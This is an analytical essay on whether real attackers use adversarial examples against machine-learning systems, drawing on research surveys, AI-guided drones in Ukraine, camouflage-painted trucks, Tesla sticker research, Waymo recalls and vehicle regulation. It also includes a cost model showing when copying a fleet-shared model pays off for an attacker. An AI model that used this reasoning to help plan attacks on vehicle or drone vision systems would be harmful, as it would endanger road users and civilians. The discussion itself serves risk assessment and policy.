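For their 2023 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or attackers calculating gradients. Their search is now about four years old. The newer search did not repeat it or cover police, court or insurance records.

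An entry in a collection of AI incidents or attacks doesn't prove that an attack took place. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 159*, for example, is Keen Lab's security research on a Tesla. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In some cases, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In its discussion of model extraction, the survey by Zhao and colleagues cites a real crime, a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, but it didn't involve a vehicle.

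The absence of reports, however, is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because victims may not realise what happened to them. A car that misses an altered sign behaves much like one that misses a dirty sign, and the attacker can take the sign down afterwards. If investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each attack, there would be a 36% chance that 20 attacks produced no report at all. Apruzzese and colleagues describe their own lack of evidence as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a nearly impossible proof, and call for forensic research on adversarial examples.

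### Captured drones and painted trucks

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that had selected its final target without a human pilot exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Investigators examined its computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, and others from intact test drones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the computers had no encryption, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing which kinds of object the drone would attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* gives the same account. Neither article mentions anyone copying the recognition model's weights.

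The software had learned to recognise propane tanks. Zaporizhzhia's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Defenders could use a target list to decide which objects to disguise, but Tom's Hardware does not link the sheeting to the recovered code or report whether the sheeting works.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone centre, said that his engineers had opened the computer of a Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. They ran it in simulated flight, he said, and had it find and attack targets until they understood how it worked. Mironov (2026) reported this in *Russian Engineers Hacked the Brain of the Ukrainian "Hornet" Drone*, an article for the Russian state news site Vesti. If the claim is true, the engineers could test camouflage on the model before painting any trucks. But the claim comes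 only from the Russian side, and the article mentions no adversarial inputs.

In Vzglyad's *Military Expert Knutov* (2026), the Russian commentator Yuri Knutov expects the hack to help Russian forces tune their jammers to the Hornet's radio frequencies and help engineers reuse its machine vision in Russian systems. He does not suggest using the model to design deceptive patterns. Knutov also says the Hornet is hard to capture intact because its foam body shatters in a crash and it carries several detonators. Such self-destruction would also hinder model extraction, but cars can't use this defence.

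Russian forces were trying to confuse such drones months earlier. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* described military trucks painted with bold stripes. The stripes are adversarial examples in a broad sense, but nothing in the article suggests that the painters had a copy of the model.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may work because the trucks no longer look like the images the model learned from. He expected any one pattern to stop working once developers retrained the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, but the other side could then change the paint again. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. The article gives no figures on how often drones missed the painted trucks.

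### The case that attackers use simpler means

Sceptics expect attacks like striped paint, because they are cheap and need no access to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority.

Part of the evidence comes from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. But examining only these pages could have missed the most successful attacks. A strong adversarial example makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, so pages misjudged in this way would not have been among the 9,000.

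Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their aim with the least money and effort, and that researchers measure these badly. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

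RAND, a US research organisation, similarly writes that many proposed attacks have "questionable real-world relevance". Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which practitioners replied "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems. The survey covered machine learning in general, so it doesn't show what engineers at car or drone makers think.

Tesla gave a similar answer to Keen Lab in 2019, after stickers on the road had sent one of its cars towards the oncoming lane. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, a company spokesperson said the stickers were "not a realistic concern" because the driver can take over at any time. Keen Lab stood by its conclusion that someone could partly control the car without connecting to it. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, compared the altered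 road to a booby trap and said it would be extremely difficult to decide where a maker's responsibility for such tampering should end.

Tesla's argument depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Dans's comparison applies to any car, since a person who wants to cause a crash can remove a stop sign. Robotaxis have also proved easy to disrupt without any knowledge of their software. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

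An altered sign could, however, remain a hazard for longer than a missing one, because human drivers may still read it correctly and have no reason to report it.

### How a copy changes the cost

Some of the sceptics' arguments concern systems that an attacker can't physically obtain. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detection software impractical, partly because outsiders can't obtain the deployed model's gradients and the system isn't designed to let them query it. Neither obstacle stops someone who owns a device and can extract its model.

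The same is true of Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' examples. It has four layers, and the first ones block attackers who send large numbers of queries. The filter also responds with a delay, so an attacker may not know which action triggered the response. By contrast, the owner of a drone or doorbell camera can often see at once how the device responds and try again.

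A copy of the model is useful even to an attacker who never calculates a gradient. Nasr and colleagues consider an attacker who makes random changes to an input, keeps the best and repeats. This is easiest to do on a private copy.

Sharing a model across a fleet also spreads the cost of the attack. Let F be the cost of copying the model and designing a sign, c the cost of putting up each sign, and p the chance that a sign works. If the attacker puts up n signs, the average cost of each success is

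(F + n × c) / (n × p)

Suppose F is $20,000 and c is $50. These figures are invented for illustration because researchers rarely publish real ones. If p is 80%, each success costs about $25,000 with one sign and $87.50 with 1,000 signs. If a cruder method costs $200 per success, copying the model is cheaper once there are at least 182 signs. If p is 5%, copying is never cheaper, because putting up the signs alone costs $1,000 per success.

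The sceptics are therefore probably right that an attacker with one victim would rarely recover the cost of copying a model. Their argument is weaker for an army that wants to hide thousands of trucks from one type of drone. Even then, copying is worth the cost only if the pattern works on most of the drones, and the army may have to pay part of F again after each model update.

### One fault in every robotaxi

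Robotaxi recalls show that a single software fault can affect a whole fleet. The best-documented recent examples come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 3,067 affected vehicles. The first known case was on 22 September, shortly after Waymo installed the release widely. Engineers identified the fault in October, and all the cars had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

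The next spring, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The fleet calculation describes this kind of shared failure, although the filing doesn't report how many other cars passed the cones correctly.

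| Fault | Vehicles | From first listed event to last update | Installing the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 56 days | 12 days |
| Entering freeway construction zones, spring 2026 | 3,871 | 79 days | 13 days |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | About 4,500 | No remedy by 20 November | – |

In the first two filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, meaning that every car ran the faulty software. A car with the defect would not necessarily make the mistake each time it met a bus or a construction zone.

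The third recall followed 11 incidents after 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of them happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from freeway closures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred the cars from its freeways two days later.

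The school-bus repair may also have failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the regulator is investigating nearly 3,000 cars because most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. The repair times in the table therefore measure only how fast Waymo can change its software, since a change may not remove the fault.

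Waymo can act quickly because it owns and monitors all its cars. After one entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, all 3,791 cars had an interim update by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The update tightened restrictions on driving in bad weather, which is much simpler than retraining a model. Makers of privately owned cars have less control over updates and may receive less information about errors.

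All of these faults were accidental, and nobody designed the buses or cones to deceive a car. The school-bus fault was in predicting what others would do, not in recognising the bus. The recalls are evidence that cars with the same software share its faults, but not that an adversarial example made on one car works on another.

### What the law requires

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, comes closest to a binding rule on these attacks. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use it. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, protect against them, test the protections, monitor vehicles in use for attacks, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

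The regulation lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle as a threat, which would cover a model stored in the vehicle. It also lists manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The text doesn't mention adversarial examples, so it's debatable whether a maker must consider a printed sign. For approval, the authority checks the protections by testing a vehicle of the relevant type, and the regulation doesn't require a comparison across many units.

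Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and against attacks on confidentiality. But under Article 2, most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. Instead, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The same applies to drones covered by EU aviation law, and the Act excludes military systems altogether.

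In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report and repair it, whatever the cause. A security weakness can count as a defect even if no criminal has exploited it. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. This duty begins only once someone has found the problem, so it doesn't require manufacturers to look for adversarial examples before selling a car.

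California's order of November 2026 also applies to a whole fleet, barring Waymo's cars from the state's freeways until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. CBS News reports that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Its report does not mention deliberate attempts to deceive the cars.

Other documents offer only guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines extraction and adversarial attacks and describes possible defences, but sets no minimum level of protection for products. None of these laws or documents requires a maker to test many units of one product against the same altered object.
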